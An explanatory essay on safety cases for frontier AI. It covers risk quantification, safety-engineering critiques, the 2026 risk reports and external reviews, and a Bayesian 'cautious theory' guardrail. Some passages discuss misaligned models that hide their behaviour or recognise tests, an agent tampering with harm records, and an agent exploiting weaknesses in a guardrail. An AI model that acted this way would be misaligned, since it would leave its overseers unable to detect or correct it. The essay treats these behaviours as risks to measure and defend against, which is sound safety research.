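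The dispute matters less for numbers that come from measurements. "At most two wrong answers a year about dangerous drugs" has a clear meaning, and anyone can check the calculation behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise advise that if the aim is to establish a probability, the claim should state it and the argument should support it directly. The probability that the labelled cases resemble real questions depends much more on judgement, and a precise figure for it can make people overestimate how much is known.

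Some doubts are hard to express as a probability. In the cyberattack example, the developer relies on monitoring after release because nobody can test for attacks that don't exist yet. To decide whether to accept the chance that monitoring fails, the developer must estimate how much harm those same unknown attacks could do. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to limit damage whatever its cause.

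### The critique from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (March 2026) criticise how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. They object mainly that the adapted versions justify a system mainly by testing the finished product. They argue that an aircraft is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. A safety case should accompany a system from its design until its retirement.

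They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made. One example of weak argument is the cyberattack template that Barrett and colleagues used, which gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of attack but no argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues expanded the template to include such an argument, but they present their version as an illustration with known gaps.

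Feakins and colleagues recommend starting from a list of hazards. The developer tries to remove each hazard, then reduces its probability or severity, and records the remaining risk, for which someone has to accept responsibility. British regulation uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. By this standard, a certificate of one error in 1,000 wouldn't be enough for the medication assistant if paying a pharmacist $40,000 a year could prevent most of the remaining deaths.

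The standard is harder to apply to the largest risks. If a system could cause human extinction, the severity seems unlimited, so almost any cost of prevention would be proportionate. Feakins and colleagues also note that frontier AI lacks established industry standards from which to derive specific safety requirements. Their example safety case covers deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, and lists evidence from before, during and after deployment.

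The criticism of relying on tests of the finished product is sound, especially if a model can distinguish tests from real use. But it is hard to derive a failure rate from evidence of careful development, even for conventional software. A safety case for a language model will probably need both kinds of evidence.

### What developers claimed in 2026

Aviation standards limit catastrophic failures to about $10^{-9}$ per hour, but the leading AI developers mostly describe the risk of catastrophe in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, into eight claims. One is that expected harm from known misalignment is "low". Another is that severe misalignment that broadly affects a model's behaviour without anyone noticing is "very unlikely".

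In April, Anthropic called the overall risk from its Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. These two ratings show that the risk was judged to be higher, but not by how much. If "very low" meant one in 10,000 and "low" meant one in 1,000, the risk rose tenfold, but if they meant 1% and 2%, it only doubled.

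Putting numbers on the eight claims wouldn't be enough to calculate the risk either. A catastrophe requires both dangerous misalignment and safeguards that fail to stop it. Models that could hide their behaviour well would make it harder both to find the misalignment and to stop the harm, so one can't multiply the two probabilities as if they were independent. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be very good at hiding their behaviour, but lists the possibility that this claim is wrong as a limitation of its argument.

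Outside reviewers have accepted some of these verbal ratings and rejected others. The evaluation group METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, which can't rule out rare failures. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported a "very low" rating for the risks of automated research.

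How well outsiders can check the evidence depends on their access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. Such a review can find faults in the reasoning, but it can't independently verify the underlying data.

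Mistakes in the evidence can go unnoticed for a long time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters. A safety case that assumed the filters covered all use would have had a false premise for those eleven months, even if the filters did well in tests.

OpenAI has proposed procedures for finding such faults. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This extends the argument to development, as Feakins and colleagues had urged six months earlier. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities add complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

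According to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team has to look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report. Each senior reviewer can veto the training run, and auditors get enough access to check the case. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. These rules should make unsound evidence easier to catch, but they don't set a numerical limit on risk.

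OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes layers of protection that include isolated environments during research, close monitoring of internal use, and protection against misuse after release. To estimate a failure probability for such layers combined, a safety case would need evidence about how often they fail together.

### Bounds over all plausible theories

A calibrated probability averages over plausible theories, so it can hide a serious danger that only a minority of them predict. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the most pessimistic plausible theory instead. The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If even the most worried member considers an action safe enough, then so does the member who is right.

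Suppose three theories about how two drugs interact fit the available data to different degrees.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs don't interact | 70% | 0.1% |
| Weak interaction | 25% | 2% |
| Strong interaction | 5% | 40% |

The average chance of harm is about 2.6%, and the cautious estimate is 40%. A system with a 5% limit would therefore give the advice if it used the average but not if it used the cautious estimate.

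The cautious estimate needs a rule for which theories are plausible enough to count. The researchers order the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. If $I_\alpha$ is the set of theories they keep, the bound is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \text{true theory}) \le \max_{i \in I_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \text{theory } i).$$

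The guarantee holds for all inputs $x$ and at all times, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the probability that the system gave the true theory before seeing any data. For example, if that probability was 10% and $\delta$ is 5%, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.005, so all three theories about the drugs count. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the strong-interaction theory would be excluded and the "cautious" estimate would fall to 2%, below the average.

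This pointwise guarantee also covers inputs that an attacker selects, and it doesn't require the data to be independent draws from a fixed population. No useful method can offer all this without further assumptions. The assumption here is that the true theory is among those the system considers. If it isn't, the guarantee fails, as it does in KWIK learning.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. The agent considered 1,024 possible descriptions of the rewards, all equally likely at the start. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was too high.

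With $\alpha$ close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but also earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary average. A 95% guarantee in this game would require $\alpha$ below 0.00005, where the guardrail was extremely cautious. The theoretical guarantee may therefore have little practical use unless the data rule out most of the alarming theories.

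As in the chemical plant example, a limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. A guardrail that used the true probabilities still allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action, since a 10% risk on each of 25 actions gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

The evidence can also mislead the system about what counts as harm. As long as people record harm correctly, the theories "an action is bad if it causes harm" and "an action is bad if someone records harm" fit the data equally well. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail keeps both theories and can block a first attempt to tamper with the records. If an attempt succeeded, the data would then favour the wrong theory.

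Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for realistic systems. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate them, but the bound would then be only as reliable as the network's estimates. An agent could learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates, so the guardrail would need protection against inputs chosen to exploit its errors.
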